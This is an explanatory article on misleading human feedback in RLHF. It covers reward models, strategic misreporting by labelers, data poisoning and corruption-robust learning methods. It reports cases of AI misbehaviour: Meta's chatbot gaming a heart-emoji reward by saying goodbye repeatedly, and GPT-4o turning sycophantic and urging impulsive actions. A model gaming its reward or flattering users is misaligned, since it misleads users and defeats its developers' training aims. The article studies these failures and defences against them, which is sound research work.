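# Deliberately misleading user feedback and the robustness of learned reward signals

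## How systems learn from feedback, and the ways feedback can mislead

Deliberately misleading feedback is a false rating, click or comparison that a person gives on purpose to a system that learns from such signals. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and coding assistants all learn this way, at least in part. Users may misstate what they think because they want to keep something private, steer the system toward their own ends, or break it. How much harm a false signal does depends on how feedback is processed and used to update the model.

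### From a comparison to a reward

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a kind tone, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow and expensive. Comparing two answers is much easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the example of a person asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Preference data consists of records like this one, showing which output a person preferred or whether they approved of an output. A labeler is anyone whose feedback enters training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

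The interface used to collect feedback affects the data. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows several versions: two answers side by side with a five-point scale and a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale with no tie, a single thumbs up or down, and a choice among several images. On the eight-point scale, a labeler with no opinion still has to favor one answer.

A training algorithm needs a number to maximize, and the usual way to get one from a pile of verdicts is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

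P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two rewards are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Adding ten points to every reward changes nothing, since the formula uses only the gap between rewards. The formula can also estimate the gap from people's preferences. If 73% of people prefer A, the estimated gap is about 1.

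A reward model does this estimation for answers in general. Engineers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The resulting model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, even one that no one has rated. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, training may exploit weaknesses of the reward model and leave the answers no better.

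Some methods train the chatbot directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single good-or-bad mark on each output, which is the form that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback takes.

### Ordinary users as labelers

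Paid annotators work from written guidelines, and someone can check their work. Companies now also train on the reactions of people who never agreed to any guidelines. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if they rate a reply, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if they have otherwise opted out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, collects users' responses to its current coding model, turns them into reward signals, and tests and deploys an updated model as often as every five hours. Recommendation feeds have long learned from clicks, views and likes. On the social network X, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, a model predicts how likely each user is to engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those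 predictions.

Meta has published the most detailed account of a chatbot trained on such signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. This gives each heart, including any given insincerely, roughly a hundred times its natural weight relative to the replies without one.

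In live tests, the most heavily optimized version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline but scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so farewells scored well, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations, the model said goodbye turn after turn to people who were not leaving.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Within two days the company saw that the model had become sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28.

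In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an early assessment that the update's combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others affected how the model handled memory and fresher data. OpenAI didn't break down their effects, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. User reactions had also misled the company before launch. In small trials, people who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI let that outweigh the concerns of expert testers who thought its behavior felt slightly off.

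People approved of replies they liked, and training on their sincere approval helped produce a worse assistant. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that raters were dishonest.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and the starting model sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers get a higher reward on average than the correcting ones. The shift also scales with the product of the two answers' original shares, so it is much larger for a model that wavers than for one that almost always corrects the user. Under heavier training, comparing the average rewards is no longer enough to predict the change, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high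 rewards can dominate. The bias toward agreement comes from labelers who like to hear that they are right, and optimization amplifies it.

### Five motives

Sincere ratings can mislead a system, so a misleading label does not prove that the labeler lied. Misleading feedback has at least five sources: honest disagreement, carelessness, self-protection, attempts to steer the system, and sabotage. Only the last three are deliberate.

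Honest disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found opposed preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements came at least partly from things like length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people can reasonably differ over which they would rather read. Standard reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which everyone agreed, so a chatbot trained on them learns one group's preference as though everyone shared it.

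It can be hard to tell whether inconsistent ratings come from carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same reply, which merely repeated the prompt. Some of this is surely inattention. But inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labelers had no preference to report and gave a number because the task required one.

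Even when nobody intends to mislead, errors in feedback can bias it in one direction instead of cancelling out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators scored content about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

People sometimes mislead a system deliberately to protect themselves, so that it learns less about them or does not act against them. Someone worried about one illness might open articles on a dozen others to hide which one it is. Researchers call this obfuscation, which means adding false or irrelevant signals to one's own data. Similarly, a person who knows that one thumbs-up can send a whole conversation into training has a reason to hold back, or to disguise what the conversation was about.

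Steering means giving feedback to influence the system's behavior. A labeler who finds an answer passable may rate it terrible because an honest rating would move the system too little. This is strategic misreporting, feedback that differs from one's real preference in order to change what the system learns. The same problem is well known in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes learning from comparisons as an implicit voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which gives an option points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Under many such rules, a voter can gain by casting an insincere ballot. When users coordinate to move a system toward a shared goal, this is called collective action.

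A saboteur wants the system to work badly, or to misbehave on cue. The technique saboteurs use is usually called data poisoning, which means inserting false data into training so that the resulting model behaves differently. The term applies whatever the purpose, so people who try to steer the system may be poisoning data too.

An analyst looking at a log of ratings can rarely tell users' motives apart. A thumbs-down on a refusal, for example, looks the same whether the user honestly found the refusal silly, hit the wrong button, or hoped to train the model to comply next time. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request, even when declining is right, and that their reward model had learned to penalize valid refusals. They tried to remove the offending data with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. In the end they kept most of that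 data, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

Paid annotation is not much easier to check. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference data has no answer key, and annotators disagree with one another, so a manager cannot grade them by counting mistakes. Repeating a question will expose annotators who contradict themselves, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it will miss someone who consistently interprets "helpful" in an unusual way. By the same logic, it will also miss someone who lies consistently.

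### Random errors and aimed ones

The learning algorithm fits patterns in feedback and has no access to the motives behind it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, draws the distinction that matters for this kind of learning, between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

Take a question on which 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that share into a reward gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Now flip a random 20% of the labels. That is a realistic amount: noise in preference annotations often exceeds 20% in real datasets, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). The observed share for A now consists of the A labels that survived plus the B labels that flipped:

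0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

The estimated gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, so A loses almost half its lead but still scores higher. Given enough labels, A would score higher at any flip rate below one half, and a learner given the rate could recover the original 80%.

A small group can also reverse the result of a question it chooses without changing any honest labels. Suppose the question has 20 honest labels, 16 for A and 4 for B. If 15 people agree to submit B, B leads 19 to 16 and the estimated gap becomes −0.17. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, the corruption fraction (ε), which is the share of feedback that is false, is then just 0.15%. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would falsify about 2,000 of them. With only 20 labels per question, that would reverse a few winners by chance, but nobody could choose which ones. The group needed only 15 labels because it put them all on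 one question, where they made up 43% of the total.

Training then exaggerates the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues show that, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal trained model multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the original model gives the two answers equally often, training on the clean labels raises the odds to about a million to one in favor of A. Training on the randomly flipped labels raises them to about 1,900 to one, a difference no user would notice. After training on the coordinated labels, the model gives B about 85% of the time, although B received only 54% of the labels on the question and 20% of the honest ones.

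The arithmetic treats the question in isolation, but a real reward model applies what it learns from one question to similar ones. Honest labels on similar questions may therefore pull the estimate back toward A, and the 15 false labels may skew answers to questions the group never saw.

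## Why labelers with a stake in the result can gain by misreporting

In the example above, the 15 people had to act together to reverse the result on a question because each could add only one label. Someone who labels many answers can sometimes change the result alone by exaggerating.

Suppose five labelers compare a chatbot's replies. Each has a weight for humor, the amount that one extra unit of humor adds to their reward. The true weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. They average 0.12, so a developer who wants the highest average reward will train the chatbot to joke as much as possible. If the last labeler reports −1 instead, the average becomes −0.04 and the developer trains it to joke as little as possible. On a humor scale from −1 to 1, the lie raises that labeler's own reward from −0.2 to 0.2, while the group's true average reward falls from 0.12 to −0.12. A developer who used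 the median, the middle value of the ordered list, would have got 0.2 with or without the lie.

Labelers never state their weights, so the developer uses the Bradley-Terry formula to infer them from the labelers' comparisons. When two replies differ by one unit of humor, a labeler with a weight of −0.2 picks the drier one 55% of the time, and a labeler with a weight of −1 picks it 73% of the time. To exaggerate, a labeler only has to choose the drier reply more often than their real taste would lead them to, so no single label looks odd.

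### Misreporting as a formal problem

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how far this problem extends. Their model has k labelers, each of whom judges n pairs of answers that the developer picked in advance. Every answer has d known features, such as length or humor, and a labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of those features. The developer wants a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers, that maximizes average welfare:

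W(π) = (1/k) × [J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_k(π)]

Here J_i(π) is labeler i's true expected reward under policy π. Labelers care about the estimated rewards only because those rewards affect how the trained system behaves.

An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their true weights. A strategic labeler picks different weights and answers every pair as a person with those weights would, including the occasional inconsistency. In the model, labelers cannot flip individual labels after the fact, because a flip could also correct a chance error.

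A learning rule is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. In the model, this means that for every labeler i and every false set of weights,

expected J_i after an honest report ≥ expected J_i after the false report

and that this holds whatever data the other labelers submit, true or false. Under such a rule, a labeler has no reason to guess what anyone else will do.

### How exaggeration pays under existing methods

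Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a labeler can use the same small lie to manipulate two methods for learning from people whose tastes differ. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and colleagues, maximizes a cautious estimate of the labelers' combined reward. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

Suppose answer A has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth, and answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so Pessimistic Social Welfare selects A and the first labeler gets a reward of 0.5. Now suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth by reporting a weight of −1 for it. Under the reported weights, A is worth 0 to the first labeler and 0.5 in total, so B wins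 with 0.75. The first labeler's real reward rises to 0.75, and the second labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The example for MaxMin-RLHF changes the second labeler's weights to 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth. With honest reports, A gives both labelers 0.5, while B gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375. The method selects A because the worst-off labeler does better under A than under B. This rule gives labelers a reason to appear worse off than they are. If the first labeler feigns the same dislike of warmth, A appears to give that labeler 0, so the method switches to B and the first labeler's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

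These lies do modest damage, but one labeler can ruin the policy for everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this using a feature that nobody cares about. In a numerical version of their construction, there are 11 labelers and the method allows weights of up to 10. Ten labelers care only about accuracy and the eleventh cares only about rhyme, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9999 units of accuracy and nothing else. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of rhyme and 0.99995 units of semicolons, the feature nobody cares about. With honest reports, A's total score is 9.9990 and B's is 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler reports a weight of 10 for semicolons and zero for everything else, B scores 9.9995 and A still scores 9.9990, so the system switches to B. By their true preferences, the liar gains 0.01 and each of the other ten drops from 0.9999 to zero.

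The lie works because the method treats consistent answers as a sign of strong feeling. A labeler with a weight of 10 almost always makes the same choice between two answers one unit apart, and so has as much influence as ten people with a weight of 1. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would stop the lie from working in the semicolon example, since the liar would then count for 1 against 10, but it would not remove the incentive to lie. In the first detail-and-warmth example, the false report would still win after rescaling, by 0.53 to 0.50.

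### The election inside an ordinary reward model

Both of those methods estimate a separate set of weights for each labeler, but most reward models pool everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found that this pooling produces the implicit Borda count mentioned earlier, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that it can give labelers a reason to misreport. If labelers compare every pair of answers equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the answers by how many comparisons each one wins, which is also how Borda scores rank them.

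For example, five labelers might each compare every pair among three answers, A, B and C. Three labelers rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. If the two who like B best claim to prefer C to A, A's total drops to six, C's rises to two, and B comes first with seven.

Only two of the 15 labels are false. Neither compares A with B, but together they make the system favor B. A still leads B by three to two in the labels that compare them directly, and an auditor who checked only those labels would find no false ones.

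*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a setting in which labelers gain nothing by lying about which answer they prefer, as those two did. In its model, the deployed system picks each option as often as the reward model predicts that labelers would, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. The system's overall effect is then a weighted average of the effects that the labelers' own choices would have had. If labelers are perfectly consistent, they can misstate the direction of a preference but not its intensity, and RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule that amounts to voting on separate issues. Less consistent labelers can exaggerate intensity, but the departure from that rule shrinks exponentially as they become more consistent.

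That protection probably does not carry over to a heavily optimized chatbot. When training exaggerates a lead to a million to one, as in the earlier example, the chatbot almost always produces the top-scoring option, so a labeler can again gain by lying about C.

### The price of removing the incentive

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, severely limits how far a cleverer way of combining labels can remove the incentive to misreport. It applies to any voting rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings and under which at least three candidates can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

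With two candidates, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less can only hurt you. Adding a third candidate can let voters gain by misreporting their preferences. Supporters of a hopeless candidate can vote for their second choice, and supporters of B can falsely rank A below C, as the two labelers did. The theorem shows that no rule rules out every such gain unless it ignores all voters but one.

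To apply this to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with one feature that no other answer has. Each voter becomes a labeler whose weight is 1 for their favorite answer, just under 1 for their second choice, and barely above zero for the rest. These weights preserve the voter's ranking. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, so by the theorem the method must either follow a single labeler or choose only between two fixed answers.

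Suppose the method follows only one labeler's ranking out of ten. That labeler ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method selects A, for a total reward of about 1, when B would have given almost 10. A method limited to two fixed answers does no better, since every labeler may prefer a third answer.

Choosing at random does not help either. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof lottery can only mix the same two kinds of rule, for example by drawing a labeler at random and giving that person's favorite answer. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favorite, which the other nine hardly value, and all ten share a second choice that they value almost as much as their favorites. The draw always picks someone's favorite, with a total value of about 1, even though the shared second choice has a total value of nearly 10. Having the lottery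 sometimes choose between a fixed pair of answers helps little, because when many answers could be the compromise, the right one will almost never be in the pair.

For any strategyproof method, there is some group of k labelers for whom it does about k times worse than the best policy. More data cannot close this gap, because it exists even when the method knows every reported weight exactly. The abstract of the NeurIPS version adds the qualification "in the worst case", which was missing from the first preprint's abstract, although the preprint's theorem was already about the worst case. The published abstract also describes the damage a single strategic labeler can do in stronger terms, as arbitrarily large, where the preprint's abstract had "substantially misaligned".

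### The pessimistic median

All the worst cases above depend on answers that exclude one another, so giving A more often means giving B less often. Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by assuming that no such conflicts exist. They require the feature levels that policies can reach to form a hyperrectangle, which means the developer can set humor anywhere in its range without restricting length, warmth or any other feature. Real chatbots do not quite satisfy this, since a reply cannot be both very short and very detailed.

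Within a box, the best policy turns each feature all the way up if its combined weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative, so only the sign matters. The labeler with a humor weight of −0.2, who faces a median of 0.2, can't make that median negative by lying. Reporting −1 leaves it unchanged, because the labeler was already below it, and reporting a positive weight could only push it up. If the median had been negative, the labeler would already have had the policy they wanted. So honesty is always at least as good as lying, a property of medians that Hervé Moulin studied in voting in 1980.

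The full algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, must estimate each labeler's weights from comparisons, which it can do only approximately. For each labeler, it finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and constructs a region around them that very likely contains the weights the labeler is reporting. It then collects every median that could arise from weights in these regions, taking the median separately for each feature. Finally, it scores each policy by its worst result over that collection and picks the policy with the best score. This pessimistic scoring keeps the algorithm from relying on features it has little evidence about.

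If the algorithm could see the weights themselves, it would be exactly strategyproof under the box assumption. With estimates, it is only approximately so. A labeler who likes humor slightly, with a weight of 0.05, might come out as disliking it through bad luck in the labels. If that labeler sits near the middle of the group, the accident could flip the median, and exaggerating is a way to insure against it. With high probability, labeler i's gain from lying is at most

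constant × κ_i × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n]

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound rises with the number of features, d, and falls with the number of labels per person, n, so halving it takes four times as many labels from each person. The coverage term κ_i is large when labeler i's comparisons say little about some of the policies that training might produce. Performance guarantees in this field usually need good coverage only of the best policy. Here a lie could lead training almost anywhere, so the comparisons have to cover everything.

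The constant in the bound can also be large. The estimation error behind the bound contains the factor 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where L and B cap the size of the features and of the weights. The factor is about 5 if L × B is 1, and about 22,000 if it is 10. It grows because when one answer is much better than another, nearly everyone picks it, so the labels carry little information about how much better it is.

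A second bound limits how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one:

constant × √[d × log(k/δ) / k] + constant × k × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n] × coverage of the best policy

This holds if labelers are honest, and also if they follow any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the others do. The first term arises from using a median when the goal is an average, and it shrinks as labelers join. The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers, k. Going from 10 labelers to 100 therefore takes roughly 100 times as many labels from each, or 1,000 times as many in total, to keep the second term the same size. The factor of k remains even when all the labelers have identical tastes.

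Whether the first term shrinks depends on how tastes vary. The first preprint treats labelers' weights as random draws from one distribution and uses a lemma under which the median of many draws approaches their mean. This holds for a symmetric distribution but can fail for a skewed one. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of 0.1 for some feature and 40% have a weight of −0.5. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.14, however many labelers there are. The algorithm would favor the feature because a majority mildly likes it, although the group as a whole would be better off with less of it. The policy can approach the best one only if the mean and median at least have the same sign. A median is hard to manipulate because it ignores how strongly people feel, but sometimes strength of feeling should decide the outcome.

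The guarantee also covers only labelers who act alone. Take three labelers with weights for humor and length of (1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5). Honest reports give a median of −0.1 for each feature, so humor and length both go down, and the first two labelers get a reward of −0.9 each. If those two agree to report positive weights for both features, humor and length go up and the two get 0.9 each. In this example, such vote trading also raises the group's total reward from −0.8 to 0.8, because it lets the first two labelers express strong preferences that the median had discarded.

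The algorithm also requires each labeler's identity and enough labels from each person to estimate weights for every feature. A paid annotator with thousands of comparisons might supply enough, but a typical chatbot user who leaves an occasional heart or thumbs-up will not. Users also choose what to talk about and which replies to rate, whereas in the model the developer assigns the comparisons, so a labeler cannot affect κ_i. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave for future work restricted policies, other models of how people choose, and the nonlinear rewards that neural reward models use.

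### Paying for the truth

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who can gain or lose only through the outcome. Adding payments changes their incentives, and the best-known payment scheme, named VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each participant for the loss that their report imposes on everyone else.

In the humor example, the other four labelers have weights that add up to 0.8. The fifth labeler's lie moves humor from its maximum to its minimum, which lowers their total reward from 0.8 to −0.8, a loss of 1.6. Under VCG, the liar would pay 1.6 to gain 0.4. An honest report of −0.2 leaves the outcome unchanged and requires no payment. The developer can keep maximizing the average and does not need the box assumption. But the scheme requires a common scale for rewards and money, and participants who will agree to pay.

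*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers VCG-style training, which charges labelers, and two approaches that pay them. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others. In one simple version, a labeler earns money for agreeing with a peer on the same pair of answers and loses money for agreeing with the peer's verdicts on unrelated pairs. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer agrees equally often in both cases and earns nothing on average. Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and a forecast of what others will say, and pays more for answers that are more common than people forecast.

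These payments work well against laziness. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models annotators who decide both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and a good scheme has to make both effort and honesty worthwhile. A person who wants to steer the system is harder to sway with payments, because they will give up the bonus for honest reports if a false one is worth more to them.

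Ordinary users are an even harder case, because companies do not pay them and could hardly fine them for a thumbs-down. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical in real-world applications" and designed their median rule to work without them. Influence could substitute for payment. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that collects feedback from the same workers over many rounds and weights each worker's feedback separately. It defines such a scheme as truthful if workers gain more long-term influence or payment by reporting honestly than by misreporting. It also requires the platform's average shortfall to approach zero over time.

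A platform could offer influence to unpaid users who stay long enough to build up a record, but it needs some way to tell who has been honest to do this fairly. In an earlier design of this kind, Hao and Duan try to identify the most accurate labeler over time, which makes sense when there is a right answer. But people honestly differ about humor, so a system that rewards agreement would take influence away from people with unusual tastes and give them a new reason to misreport, by imitating the majority.

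### Knowing which lie pays

All these results establish that a profitable lie exists, but not whether a real labeler would find it. To tell the semicolon lie, a labeler has to know the features, the cap on weights and what the other ten people will report. Even in the five-person example, the last labeler has to report a weight below −0.8, and −0.7 would change nothing. A lie can also backfire if the labeler misjudges what other people will report. Suppose the Borda example had three labelers on each side, and each side ranked the other's favorite last. A, B and C would then win six comparisons each, so C would tie for first even though everyone sincerely ranks it last.

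A single dishonest labeler has less influence in a larger group. With 1,000 labelers in the same proportions as the original five, one person would need to report a weight of about −120 to reverse the sign of the average, and any sensible cap would prevent that. But if all 200 labelers who dislike humor exaggerated to −1, the average would again fall to −0.04. Each would only need a habit of rating things they dislike as harshly as possible, without coordinating or knowing anything about the others. That habit takes no extra effort, and people can discover it without any theory.

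An and Du observe that worst-case results can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that would do well on realistic data. One alternative in auction design is to train the auction rule and penalize it for the largest gain from lying that a computer search can find. However, the search can miss the most profitable lies, which makes the rule look safer than it is. For human labelers, it would be more useful to measure the lies people actually tell, which requires studies of users.

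The theory also assumes that each labeler has true weights to report or hide. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many labelers do. Drawing on sixty years of behavioral research, they argue that people often lack preferences or improvise them when making the value judgments that matter most for alignment, and that researchers should check whether labels measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. A labeler who makes up a rating on the spot has no true weights to misreport, so neither "honest" nor "strategic", as the theorems define them, applies.

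## What robust learning can guarantee when some feedback is false

A developer who cannot tell why a label is false can still assume a limit on how many labels are false. Robust methods use this limit, a corruption fraction ε, and are designed to learn the right rewards despite the false labels, whatever the motive behind them. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast these methods with their own approach, which is designed to remove the incentive to lie. How well a robust method can work depends heavily on whether the false labels are random or chosen by an opponent.

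### Undoing random flips

Suppose chance flips each label with probability ε. Let p be the share of people who really prefer answer A, and q the share of recorded labels that favor it. In general form, the earlier arithmetic for random flips is:

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + p(1 − 2ε)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the 68% in the earlier example, where ε was 20%, the correction gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.80, the original share.

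The developer needs a good estimate of ε to make this correction. From the same 68%, a guessed flip rate of 10% gives a corrected figure of 72.5%, and a guess of 30% gives 95%. The correction also multiplies any chance error in q by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and the formula divides by zero.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built the same idea into DPO, which gives each label a loss. The loss is small when the chatbot's own probabilities favor the recorded winner, and training lowers the total. Write L(A over B) for the loss on a label that prefers A, and L(B over A) for the loss on the opposite label. When the recorded label prefers A, the noise-corrected loss is

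[(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. Suppose the true label prefers A, so the record shows B with probability ε. Before dividing by 1 − 2ε, the correction multiplies the recorded label's loss by 1 − ε and subtracts ε times the opposite label's loss. Averaged over both possible records, the L(B over A) terms cancel, and the L(A over B) terms add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², or 1 − 2ε, times L(A over B). Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss that the true label would have produced.

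An older heuristic called conservative DPO adds a share of the opposite loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, even though random flips have already pulled the recorded share toward 50%. In the running example, conservative DPO would lower the 68% to about 61%. The corrected loss pushes the model harder than ordinary DPO does on every label, including the flipped ones, but this helps overall because true labels outnumber flipped ones.

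Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on a task where GPT-2 large, a small language model, continues the opening of a film review and a sentiment classifier scores how positive the result is. They flipped 40% of the preferences at random. After 1,000 training steps, the corrected method averaged a score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model first, the corrected version reached 0.94 and the uncorrected one 0.78.

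The error bound derived by Chowdhury and colleagues grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that factor. A flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many labels as clean data, 40% requires 25 times, and 45% requires 100 times. The theory assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking the results on held-out data.

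None of this helps against someone who aims false labels at one question. The correction can also be written as

p − ½ = (q − ½) / (1 − 2ε)

The correction pushes the recorded share further from 50%, so it can never change which answer is ahead. If a coordinated group has already put B ahead, the correction increases B's lead.

### When an opponent picks the false labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who can read the whole dataset and then rewrite any records, up to a share ε of the total. The attacker can flip labels and falsify the description of what the labeler compared.

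The defense first screens the descriptions for suspicious values. It then trims the data by finding the reward weights that best explain some 1 − ε share of the records and ignoring the rest. In practice, it fits the weights, drops the records that fit worst, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Trimming biases the estimate even when every label is honest. Suppose 100 honest labels split 80 for A and 20 for B, and the developer sets ε at 5%. The five records that fit worst are all votes for B, so the split becomes 80 to 15 and A's estimated share rises from 80% to 84%.

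Mandal and colleagues measure the damage as the reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best one. How fast this loss grows with ε depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons span the features that affect reward. If the comparisons vary enough along every feature, the loss grows only slightly faster than ε. Under weaker coverage conditions, it grows as √ε or as the fourth root of ε. For an ε of 1%, these terms are roughly 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before they are multiplied by constants that grow with the number of features. Under the fourth-root bound, halving the loss means cutting the false share to a sixteenth. Collecting more data with the same ε doesn't remove any of these terms. The results assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and Mandal and colleagues leave the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

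*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) considers a more limited attacker, who can bias the outcomes of s out of n comparisons, in any pattern and by any amount up to a cap, but cannot change what the labelers compare. Its method, R³M, gives every comparison its own correction term and applies a penalty, λ, for using it. If the reward model gives a recorded choice a probability below 1 − λ, the term raises that probability to 1 − λ. With λ at 0.7, a choice with a modeled probability of 5% is treated as 30% likely, so it has less influence on the learned rewards.

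If s of the n labels are false, the squared error in the learned rewards is guaranteed to be at most a constant times s/n, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulates. The bound on the error itself therefore grows as √(s/n). If false labels become a smaller and smaller share of a growing dataset, the error disappears, but if their share stays constant, it need not. The proof sets the penalty so high that every correction term is zero, which turns R³M into ordinary reward-model fitting with a cap on the rewards. The theorem thus limits how much harm a few false labels can do to an ordinary reward model, but evidence that the correction terms help has to come from experiments.

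In the hardest of those experiments, which used simulated robots, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels on the comparisons where the true rewards differed most. With about 6% of labels flipped, a simulated four-legged robot trained the ordinary way still earned 88% of the reward it would have earned with the true reward function, and one trained with R³M earned 92%. With about 25% flipped, the figures fell to 21% and 26%. R³M did better in both cases, but it recovered very little of the lost reward when a quarter of the labels were false and those were the most damaging ones to flip.

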